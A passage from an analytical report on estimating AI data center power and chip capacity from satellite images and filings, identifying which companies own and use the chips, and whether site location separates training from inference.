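Building 5 would have ten times the capacity of Building 1 with the same power. Google hadn't started construction on Buildings 4 and 5 in May 2026, so their figures are forecasts about both the buildings and the chips. The estimate for Building 3 also depends on which chips Google installed. If Google had filled it with the same chips as Building 2, its capacity would be 48,000 H100e, less than half the estimate, and it could look exactly the same from above. The estimate for an older building could be too low if Google replaced the original chips with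 newer ones.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with other evidence where it could. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that value.

The model would probably be somewhat less accurate at a new site than these results indicate, because the researchers reduced its largest error by adjusting the model, partly to fit the same reference data. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on operating choices such as fan speed, which a satellite image can't show.

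For ordinary use, Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW at about four sites in five. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain, because a wrong guess about the type of chip adds to the error in the power estimate.

Colossus 2 gives some idea of how well the method works, because the site's owner later published figures. On August 22, 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there and estimated in *xAI's Colossus 2* that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX's filing gives 210 MW for the servers. Adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment brings this to 239 MW, so the chiller-based estimate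 was about 16% too low, or 5% too low compared with the servers alone.

By June 2026 the site was much larger, and Epoch AI estimated that its cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and its gas turbines about 900 MW. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the GPU servers once a planned expansion was complete, or 946 MW of IT power. Both estimates are within about 10% of the 946 MW figure, which made the researchers confident that the expansion had happened on time. The filing gave the number of chips, but the researchers needed the outdoor equipment to infer that the company had probably installed them.

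Even a rough estimate can rule out a large claim. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image published by Epoch AI's researchers showed cooling for only 350 MW. Even at double that estimate, the most that the product specifications allow, the site would have been 300 MW short of one gigawatt.

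### Cooling equipment that misleads, or isn't visible

The cooling model depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site, it treated the large outdoor fans as part of evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) gives the combined floor area of the site's three buildings as 1.2 million square feet, an average of about 400,000 per building.

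The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes a closed loop in which hot water flows to cooling fins on each side of the site, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the one building in operation, about a quarter of the original figure. If all 172 fans serve that building, each cools about 2 MW of equipment. The slightly smaller fans at Omaha cool about 15 MW each, because evaporation absorbs so much heat.

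The researchers noticed this mistake because the answer was absurd. If the wrong formula had given 500 MW, they might have accepted the result. The listed evidence for Fairwater's power no longer includes the cooling model and now comes from company disclosures, regulatory filings and other sources.

Amazon's standard buildings are cooled with outside air and have no visible fans, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. For Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on regulatory filings and reports by other organizations. It puts the first seven buildings at 398 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 300,000 H100 chips. The head of AWS said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI considers consistent with those seven buildings.

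An observer can still make an estimate when no cooling equipment is visible, but needs documents or a statement from the company. New Carlisle again shows how much the type of chip matters. Abilene's first four buildings had 412 MW, only slightly more than Amazon's seven at New Carlisle, but had about 509,000 H100e.

### Substations, turbines and generators

A site's electrical equipment gives a separate estimate of its size. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, has three substations. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a labeled satellite image of the site showing an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. A third substation appears in an image from October 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reasoned that because it was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, it probably had the same capacity.

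The utility's announcements support this. In May 2025 it was providing xAI with 150 MW, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and was building another substation to meet a request for 150 MW more. But the utility had published these numbers before the October image, so the Federation's estimate wasn't a blind test. The method is also easier to apply when there is a substation of known capacity on the same site for comparison.

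A substation shows only what the grid can supply. Cleanview notes that Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By February 2025, Musk had reported 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online, which would need 278 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. In May, the grid was still providing 150 MW. On-site gas turbines evidently made up much of the difference, so an observer who looked only at the substations would have missed nearly half of the site's capacity.

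The Federation reports that estimates from the cooling equipment at Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. Epoch AI used Musk's chip counts to settle on 340 MW after xAI added 30,000 B200s in July 2025. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it reported more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Musk's earlier chip counts add up to 230,000, so his public statements were fairly accurate in this case.

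Backup generators are a less reliable guide to a data center's power than they used to be. Operators have often installed enough to run the whole data center at peak, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Counting generators at those sites would give too low an estimate.

Grid forecasts can err in the opposite direction. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of demand in 2026 from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, where Fairwater is. Epoch AI projects only 737 MW of IT power there by February 2027, when it expects a second building to open, and acknowledges that the two figures aren't fully consistent. Overhead accounts for some of the gap, and Microsoft may have asked for more power than its first buildings need.

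### How much images reveal

In late 2024, before Epoch AI launched its database, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, the number of chips, the type of chips and power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image. The Federation accepts that images can't show GPUs or anything else indoors, but replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of a data center's capacity.

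The objection about chip type still holds, because none of the methods described here detects which chips are installed. The observer infers the type from the owner and the date or learns it from the company. The estimates for Omaha show that the chip type can change the answer severalfold.

The number of chips is somewhat easier to estimate if the observer already knows the type. The calculation for Abilene came within 5% of Crusoe's figure, but it started from IT power that Crusoe had also disclosed. With only a typical estimate from cooling equipment, the same building could plausibly hold from about 34,000 to 66,000 chips. When Epoch AI launched the database, it claimed that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The margins are narrow enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a one-gigawatt site, but much too wide to check whether a company had exceeded a limit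 on its chips by 20%.

Heim and Pilz's point about power requires distinguishing capacity from consumption. Later work has shown that observers can often estimate capacity reasonably well from outdoor equipment, especially when they can check their estimates against permits and company statements. They still mostly can't estimate consumption, because the same fans and transformers are visible whether the chips are busy or idle.

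By September 17, 2025, xAI had removed some of Colossus 1's air-cooled chillers and was adding cooling towers, while the third substation didn't yet appear to be connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's power from 340 to 268 MW and of its computing capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e. It restored both figures from November 7, based on when the utility expected to supply the extra power. During those seven weeks, xAI may have switched off tens of thousands of GPUs, or it may have kept them running with equipment the analysts had not counted.

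## Identifying who owns the chips and who uses them

Annie Harala, a commissioner in St. Louis County, Minnesota, signed a non-disclosure agreement about a planned data center in Hermantown without knowing that Google was behind it. FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'* reports that she regrets signing and now supports a ban on such agreements. Information about the 1.8-million-square-foot project became public only after a request under the state's public records law, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Outside observers often know even less than local officials, and they need to identify both the company that owns the chips and the one that uses them.

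### Why public records often omit the user

Some developers work through shell companies and give their projects code names, as Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* describes. A shell company has no business of its own, so its name on a deed does little to identify the company that set it up.

NDAs then prevent officials from disclosing the missing name. Tom's Guide reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities had NDAs. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that they covered four of seven major data center projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about the plans more than a year in advance. *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*, an advocacy paper from the American Economic Liberties Project, lists the end user's identity among the details officials can't reveal.

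Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy. The industry says secrecy keeps competitors from learning of plans before they are announced, according to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce told legislators that landowners raise their prices once they know who is buying, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*. In Louisiana, the developer Applied Digital required local officials to sign NDAs. In NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), the head of the local development agency defended them as necessary for economic development.

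Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that some developers also want to keep the names of possible tenants private while they are still comparing sites. At that stage, a data center may not have a user yet. Fermi America, for example, cleared its land near Amarillo without a tenant.

A private contract between a cloud company and an AI developer often determines who uses a data center after it opens. Reports of these contracts tend to give the price and duration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes deals in which Meta will pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031 and pay Google $10 billion over six years, but neither figure shows which buildings house the chips.

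A cloud company may also serve many customers from the same site. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Palantir, a surveillance-technology company that buys computing services from Amazon Web Services. Someone who identifies an Amazon data center may therefore still not know whose work it runs.

### State laws and company pledges

By August 21, 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to stop state agencies and local governments from signing NDAs about large data centers. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, and attributes much of the difficulty of passing such measures to opposition from business groups.

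Florida's new law does less than many of these bills would. It doesn't ban NDAs between AI companies and state agencies, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). An older Florida law lets economic development agencies withhold certain information for 12 months while a business considers a location, and for another 12 months on request. The new law removes the extension for data centers but keeps the first 12 months, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

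In Minnesota, a House committee approved a ban on municipal NDAs in March 2026, but *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* (Minnesota Women's Press) reports that a committee rejected it in April. Pennsylvania's governor issued an executive order in August that covers only state agencies. By then, the state House had passed at least one bill against NDAs (Spotlight PA, 2026). Around the start of October, a Senate committee approved a ban covering both state and local governments (NCPA Staff, 2026, *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*).

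Under a North Dakota proposal, a company that signed an NDA with an agency could not get a permit or zoning change from that agency, and could lose a permit if the NDA was discovered later, according to News From The States.

California enacted seven data center laws in September 2026. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* describes requirements about electricity, land and water. None of these requirements would identify the AI developer using a site.

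Several companies have voluntarily given up some of these agreements. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena notes that the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

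Even a complete ban would mainly help with the earlier steps. Officials could name the company that had approached them, which would have revealed Google in Hermantown. But they couldn't name an AI developer that rented the chips two years later if nobody had told them.

### Amazon and the West Texas gas plant

GW Ranch, a planned power plant and data center campus in Pecos County, Texas, first became known as a project of Pacifico Energy, an infrastructure company. Early in 2026, The Texas Tribune reported Pacifico's claim that the 7.65-gigawatt gas plant was the largest power project in the United States. As late as July, Cleanview listed Pacifico as the developer of the 8,000-acre site and named no technology company.

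On August 4, Amazon Data Services registered a new building called "Pecos County Data Center" with the state. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the building's address, area (189,060 square feet) and estimated cost ($300 million). It names Amazon as the owner, lists the tenant as "Not Assigned", and mentions neither Pacifico nor GW Ranch. The department has a matching record for a second building at the same address.

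Amazon filed three such permits that week. Cleanview used satellite images to connect them to the gas plant, according to CTV News. The images also showed that land clearing had begun, as the San Antonio Current reported.

CTV News reports that Amazon confirmed on a Friday, evidently August 7, that it was financially backing the plant. The following Monday, Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan confirmed that the company would pay the full cost of powering its operations at the site. In *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, Webb (2026) quotes her describing a new campus "powered by new on-site generation" and designed to connect to the grid later.

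This attribution is unusually secure because Amazon confirmed it and had filed the permits under its own name. If Amazon had used an unfamiliar shell company, the images would have connected the gas plant to a data center without showing who owned it.

Cleanview says Amazon's statement verified everything Cleanview had published. The published quotations confirm that Amazon is planning a campus there with its own power supply and will pay for the electricity, but they don't identify who will use the chips. "Not Assigned" could mean that Amazon will occupy the buildings itself, and it could still rent the computing capacity to customers.

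By late August, Cleanview listed a 4,000-megawatt expansion at "AWS GW Ranch" with Amazon as its developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a reasonable guess for a major user because it is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. But there is little specific evidence linking Anthropic to this site, and Amazon has many other customers and also develops its own AI models.

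The permits may also be a poor guide to timing. They give a start date of August 1 and a completion date of December 1, 2026, which would be four months for each building. Crusoe took 15 months to open the first 200 megawatts at Abilene, so the December date may cover only part of the work or be unrealistic.

### Clues when nobody names the user

A building's design can help identify the company behind it, as it did with Amazon's Mississippi campus. But one company may use several designs. Meta opened five conventional data center buildings at New Albany, Ohio, between 2020 and 2023. It then added buildings with a new design for AI, and later tents powered by gas turbines. An observer who knew only the first design might not have recognized the tents as Meta's.

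The permit applicant is often the company that builds the site or supplies its power. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* reports that Crusoe is building a 933-megawatt gas plant in Armstrong County, Texas. OK Energy Today's *Google pushes data center growth with natural gas* (2026) reports that the plant is for the Goodnight campus, which Cleanview linked to Google using permits, satellite images and other documents. Someone who relied on Crusoe's work at Abilene might have guessed that the campus was for OpenAI.

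In a tax-abatement agreement, a local government reduces a company's taxes in exchange for investment. The Texas Tribune (2026) explains that Texas counties may negotiate these deals privately but have to vote on them in public, so experts recommend checking meeting agendas. The agreement names the company receiving the tax break, but that company may be a landlord or a shell company. County deeds may also name a landlord or a shell company.

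A project can also appear on agendas too late to be useful. In Bells, Texas, Mason McCallister saw survey markers near his home and suspected a data center. The Texas Tribune reports that he found nothing on the county's agendas and that several officials said they knew nothing about it, so he searched property records and knocked on neighbors' doors.

Utility filings describe a project's electricity needs, often without naming the customer. A December filing by AES, a power company, showed that it would connect an 850-megawatt data center to its wind and solar farms in Texas. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* matched the filing to Google after Google announced a Texas data center powered by AES. Without the announcement, the filing would not have identified the customer. Matching projects by size and location can also point to the wrong company when several are planning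 similar sites nearby.

Publicly traded companies have to disclose large customers and financial commitments, but they can leave out the customers' names. CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, because the larger one provided 72% of revenue in 2025 and Microsoft had long been CoreWeave's main customer.

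Epoch AI used the same filing to put an upper limit on Meta's use of CoreWeave. No other customer provided more than 10% of revenue, so Meta was spending at most $800 million a year there, about a third of what its contract would eventually require. This is useful evidence about Meta's total compute, but it doesn't show where any of the chips are.

A company that rents computing capacity may not be the one that uses it. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents some of it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The same can be true of a data center's tenant if the tenant is a cloud company. A lease guarantee is even less direct evidence of who uses the chips, since the guarantor has promised to pay the rent if the tenant can't, but may never use the building.

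Chip type is a better clue when someone has disclosed it. If a site has Trainium chips, Amazon probably owns them, and Anthropic is a plausible user. Google's TPUs are harder to interpret because Anthropic rents many of them and was reportedly planning to buy a large number in 2026. At a TPU site, Google could own the chips and Anthropic could use them, or Anthropic could do both.

The inference is circular if the observer guessed the chip type from the owner. Physical evidence can help avoid this. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that some buildings had the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. This suggested the same number of servers, each using more power, which fit Nvidia's newer B300 chips. B300 sales were also rising at the time.

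Job advertisements and supplier announcements can reveal that a company is working at a site. But the employer may be the facility operator, and the supplier may be working for the builder. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps data center developers communicate with residents, told Saxena's conference audience that construction workers "tell the whole town" about a project. These workers may know who is building it without knowing which AI developer will rent the chips.

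### How far attribution gets

Epoch AI gives a chip owner for 90% of its 96 sites and a user for 74%. Its more detailed records, which cover particular groups of chips at particular dates, give an owner in 88% of cases but a user in only 65% (161 of 248). A developer's announcement about a campus may not specify who uses each new group of chips, which could explain some of the difference.

These percentages count every name, including guesses, so a site whose user is labeled "speculative" counts toward the 74% as much as one whose user has confirmed the arrangement. Epoch AI's guide to the database gives no probabilities for the labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative".

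The identifications of Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user at Abilene are both rated "confident". Naming Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, as a user of the Omaha campus is speculative. Google owns the site and DeepMind needs a great deal of compute, but Google also rents chips to outside customers and uses them for search, advertising and other products, so its ownership doesn't show who uses the chips or for what.

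Even when the ownership label is confident, developers and outside investors sometimes hold part of a site's hardware through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one financial project). Epoch AI says this is true of some of xAI's data centers and will be true of Meta's future Hyperion site. Epoch names the company that controls the compute and advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets.

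It can also be unclear who counts as a chip's user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers. Epoch AI counts the chips that run it as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and records all the revenue. Epoch AI generally excludes the chips Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total, since Microsoft pays for those and OpenAI can't redirect them to research. Counting these chips differently could change the estimates for the two developers by around 10% to 25%.

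### Checking the sites against company totals

An estimate of a developer's total compute can help check the attributions. If the sites credited to a developer hold more chips than its total, one of the estimates must be wrong. If they hold far fewer, the developer must be using chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025 for all purposes, including research, training and serving customers.

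| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
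| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity at the Colossus sites |

The documentation gives a slightly different median for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies don't say exactly how they divide their chips. Google's finance chief said about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes some of DeepMind's work for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's total.

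The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks most likely means IT power. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI assumed that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year was roughly the same as the mix Nvidia sold.

They then made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. They estimated the spending rate at the end of the year and divided it by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e, about 6% less than the estimate from power. The agreement is encouraging, but the same two methods differed by about a third for the end of 2024.

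Neither method shows where the chips were. In March 2026, Epoch AI counted only two buildings at Abilene as operational, with 206 megawatts of IT power, or about 11% of the capacity that OpenAI had reported for the end of 2025. Someone who knew only about Abilene would have missed most of OpenAI's compute.

Anthropic's compute was more concentrated. Much of it came from Project Rainier, Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers full of Trainium chips. The program's main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. Many reports say Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user.

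Amazon's Mississippi campus adds about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says it also belongs to Project Rainier. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is likely to be the exclusive user, but it is less certain of this than it is for the Indiana campus.

The two campuses together have about 670,000 H100e, or 56% of Anthropic's estimated total. The other 520,000 would be elsewhere, including Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. If someone else were using the whole Mississippi campus, Anthropic would need about 720,000 H100e elsewhere. That is also possible, so the total doesn't show who uses the Mississippi campus.

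The check is weaker than it looks because the total partly depends on the sites. Epoch AI started with 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic, its competitor, to investors. To convert this to H100e, Epoch AI had to assume what share of Anthropic's power went to Trainium chips, and it based that assumption partly on Project Rainier. The assumption has only a moderate effect, since raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimated total by 15%.

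The spending figures fit the memo less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The two companies may also have calculated their spending differently. The unexplained gap is a reason for some caution about the memo's figure.

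The five medians in the table total about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100e were operational worldwide at the end of 2025, which would leave about 60% outside the five developers. If chips enter service two quarters after sale rather than one, the world total falls to about 12 million. The five could then have around half, although the longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta.

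Smaller developers of language models, companies running freely available models, and systems that recommend videos or advertisements probably use much of the rest. Other AI systems generate images or support work in biology and robotics. A large AI data center with no known user may therefore have no connection to the companies that train frontier models. Some of its users may be foreign companies that rent its chips remotely.

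### SpaceX rents its data centers to competitors

Until 2026, Colossus 1 was one of the easiest sites to attribute. xAI built it for its own use, and Epoch AI describes xAI as the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX then acquired xAI, which became SpaceXAI, and began renting some of the capacity to other AI companies.

| Customer | Capacity | Start | Price |
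|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2 | Agreement in May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month |
| Google | 110,000 GPUs | October 2026 | $920 million a month |
| Reflection AI, a startup | Amount unknown | 2026 | $150 million a month |

Anthropic was looking for more compute because demand for its models was growing quickly. Its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The SpaceX agreement would cost $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic had spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. The growth in demand suggests that Anthropic may use some of the chips to serve customers, but the terms of the deal don't rule out using them for training.

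It is also unclear how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic rents. Google's 110,000 GPUs are probably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s (H100e). If Anthropic paid the same price per H100e as Google, its monthly payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, roughly 100,000 more than Colossus 1 contains. This estimate is very rough. Colossus 1 has mostly older chips, and if they were cheaper to rent, the same payment would cover more of Colossus 2.

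The chips Google is renting are probably at Colossus 2 as well. SpaceX keeps almost all of its AI chips at its two Memphis campuses, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has only 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Anthropic has rented the whole campus. The first two batches of chips SpaceX installed at Colossus 2 had 110,000 each, so Google may be renting one whole batch, though the matching number could be a coincidence. Google also runs a cloud business, so the eventual user could be DeepMind, another part of Google or one of its cloud customers.

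Because of these agreements, attributing compute to the company that built the data center gives badly wrong results. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus campuses had about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 and Google's 110,000 GPUs account for about 560,000 of that, or 40%, without counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or Reflection's chips. Crediting the whole fleet to SpaceXAI would greatly overestimate its compute and miss compute at Colossus 1 equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025.

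The chillers, turbines and substations at Colossus 1 could look exactly the same after Anthropic took over as the user. Epoch AI now treats SpaceXAI as the only user of both campuses before May 2026 and subtracts the rented chips after that, which it can do because companies disclosed the deals. If a company privately rented chips in an existing building, this attribution could become outdated with no visible sign.

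## Whether location separates training from inference

Knowing which developer uses a site doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Many people in the data center industry infer this from location, expecting training to go to remote places with cheap or quickly available power and inference to go to cities, near users. An observer who accepted this rule could conclude that the user of a gigawatt campus in rural Texas was probably training frontier models.

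A person using a chatbot has to wait for the question and the answer to cross the network, so the chips' distance from users matters for inference. It hardly matters for training, because nobody waits for each step of a training run, although the distance between the chips themselves still matters.

Many of those who state the rule have a commercial interest in it. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* (December 2025) describes training in "remote, power-rich areas" and inference in and around large cities. Loizeau (2025) makes the same case in *The rise of AI is reshaping data-centre infrastructure and site deployment strategy* for Analysys Mason, a consultancy that advises infrastructure investors, but expects some companies to combine the two workloads. TeleGeography, a telecom research firm, repeats the rule.

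Hitachi Energy (2026), which sells grid equipment, expects training campuses of about 200 MW to several gigawatts, and inference hubs of 20 to 100 MW near major cities. Equinix, which rents out data center space, makes the strongest claim in *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025): for delay-sensitive uses, the time it takes to move data to the cloud makes "real-time AI inference impossible".

Some operators are more careful. EdgeConneX's *Building to Suit in an AI World* says that only specific uses, such as self-driving vehicles, high-frequency trading and industrial automation, may need nearby inference. EdgeCore concedes that most training still takes place in the main data center markets, and gives the example of GPT-4, which it says OpenAI trained in Des Moines, Iowa.

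### How much delay distance adds

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer through optical fiber. If the chips are 2,000 km from the user, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach them and another 10 to come back. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds some delay, so the real round trip might take 30 or 40 milliseconds.

Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the user's whole wait into parts. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

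Total delay = user to nearby server + (rounds × nearby server to chips and back) + queueing + running the model

A server near the user receives the request and passes it to the chips, which can be elsewhere. Moving the chips farther away mainly increases the travel time between the server and the chips. An ordinary chat question needs only one round trip between them, because the model streams its answer without waiting for a reply to each word.

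Running the model usually takes much longer. The figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and the effort setting controls how long they spend doing so.

| Model and setting | Wait for the first word of the answer | Time to the full answer | 20 milliseconds as a share of the first wait |
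|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 1.12 seconds | 9.15 seconds | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 3.07 seconds | 13.83 seconds | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 6.31 seconds | 17.37 seconds | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 352 seconds | 362 seconds | 0.006% |

These waits ordinarily vary by far more than the network delay. One Artificial Analysis page gives 46 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, while another, *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, gives 92. The difference is more than 2,000 times as long as a 20-millisecond round trip.

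Longer prompts also delay the start of the answer. Epoch AI turned reasoning off and found that Claude Sonnet 5 took about 0.13 seconds longer to start answering for every 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. At that rate, about 1,500 more tokens, or a few pages of text, add 20 milliseconds.

In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) measured how distance affects response time on Amazon's cloud. They sent very short prompts from seven of its regions around the world to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, running in six regions. They collected more than 900,000 measurements in August 2025 and January 2026. The typical request was fastest when the model ran in the user's own region, which is consistent with the rule.

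The slowest requests showed a different pattern. For users in London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait was shortest when the request went to another continent. Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues for busy GPUs. They couldn't see inside Amazon's service, but in the second round they also measured the time to open a connection, which stayed stable while response times fluctuated. A distant site with spare chips can therefore serve some users faster than a crowded one nearby.

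### Voice and agents

Delay matters more in spoken conversation. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), people who tried pairs of voice systems generally preferred the ones that responded faster. The favorite system took 0.96 seconds to begin speaking, so even in speech, 20 milliseconds is only 2% of the wait.

Distance will account for a larger share of the delay as models get faster. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* suggests that real-time speech benefits from a delay below 500 milliseconds. A round trip to chips 2,000 km away would take 20 milliseconds, or 4% of that, and a round trip to chips 10,000 km away would take 100 milliseconds, or 20%. Raon SpeechChat, the fastest system on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, has a delay of 40 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond round trip is half the wait. OpenAI is also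 testing a much faster way of serving GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make distance more noticeable in text as well.

Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, are the strongest argument for putting inference near users. Akamai, which sells computing close to users, warns in *The Hidden Cost of Centralized AI Inference* that a delay of 100 milliseconds can grow to 10 seconds when an agent repeatedly calls outside tools. The arithmetic is right for a hundred calls, but Akamai doesn't compare the 10 seconds with the time the whole task takes.

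Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort averaged 103 turns and 36 minutes on a set of agent tasks. A delay of 20 milliseconds per turn would add about two seconds, or 0.1%. Even with ten such delays per turn, the total would be about 1%. Akamai estimates that up to 90% of an agent's time can be spent waiting for tools and other services rather than using the GPU. Moving the GPUs closer to the user would do little to shorten that wait, though moving them closer to the tools might.

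For most text and agent products, a developer can serve users from anywhere in the same country with little loss of speed. In practice, the most capable models may run in only a few places. Martin and Dogar found Claude Opus 4.1 in three of Amazon's cloud regions, while the smaller Haiku was available much more widely.

### What else decides where a site goes

Power is often the main constraint, and it affects both training and inference. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that in some regions the wait to connect a large new user or power plant to the grid exceeds five years. McKinsey says bringing a new data center to market took 12 to 18 months in unconstrained markets in 2022, but can now take 36 months or more in places like northern Virginia. In Des Moines, San Antonio and Columbus, Ohio, power can arrive one to two years sooner and land is up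 to 70% cheaper.

A company short of chips to serve customers loses revenue while it waits for more capacity, so it has as much reason to choose the faster site as a company planning a training run. On-site gas is attractive for the same reason, since Epoch AI notes that gas plants are fairly quick to build and can run all day. Tax breaks don't depend on the workload either, and a town ban on data centers, like Lordstown's, applies to training and inference sites alike.

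*XWind* (2026) also proposes running inference in places that the rule associates with training. It would put small inference data centers at wind farms and use software to send requests to whichever site can handle them as the wind changes. Its test used 64 GPUs at three sites and records of real requests to Microsoft's cloud. The test was tiny compared with Abilene, but it shows that remote inference is at least workable.

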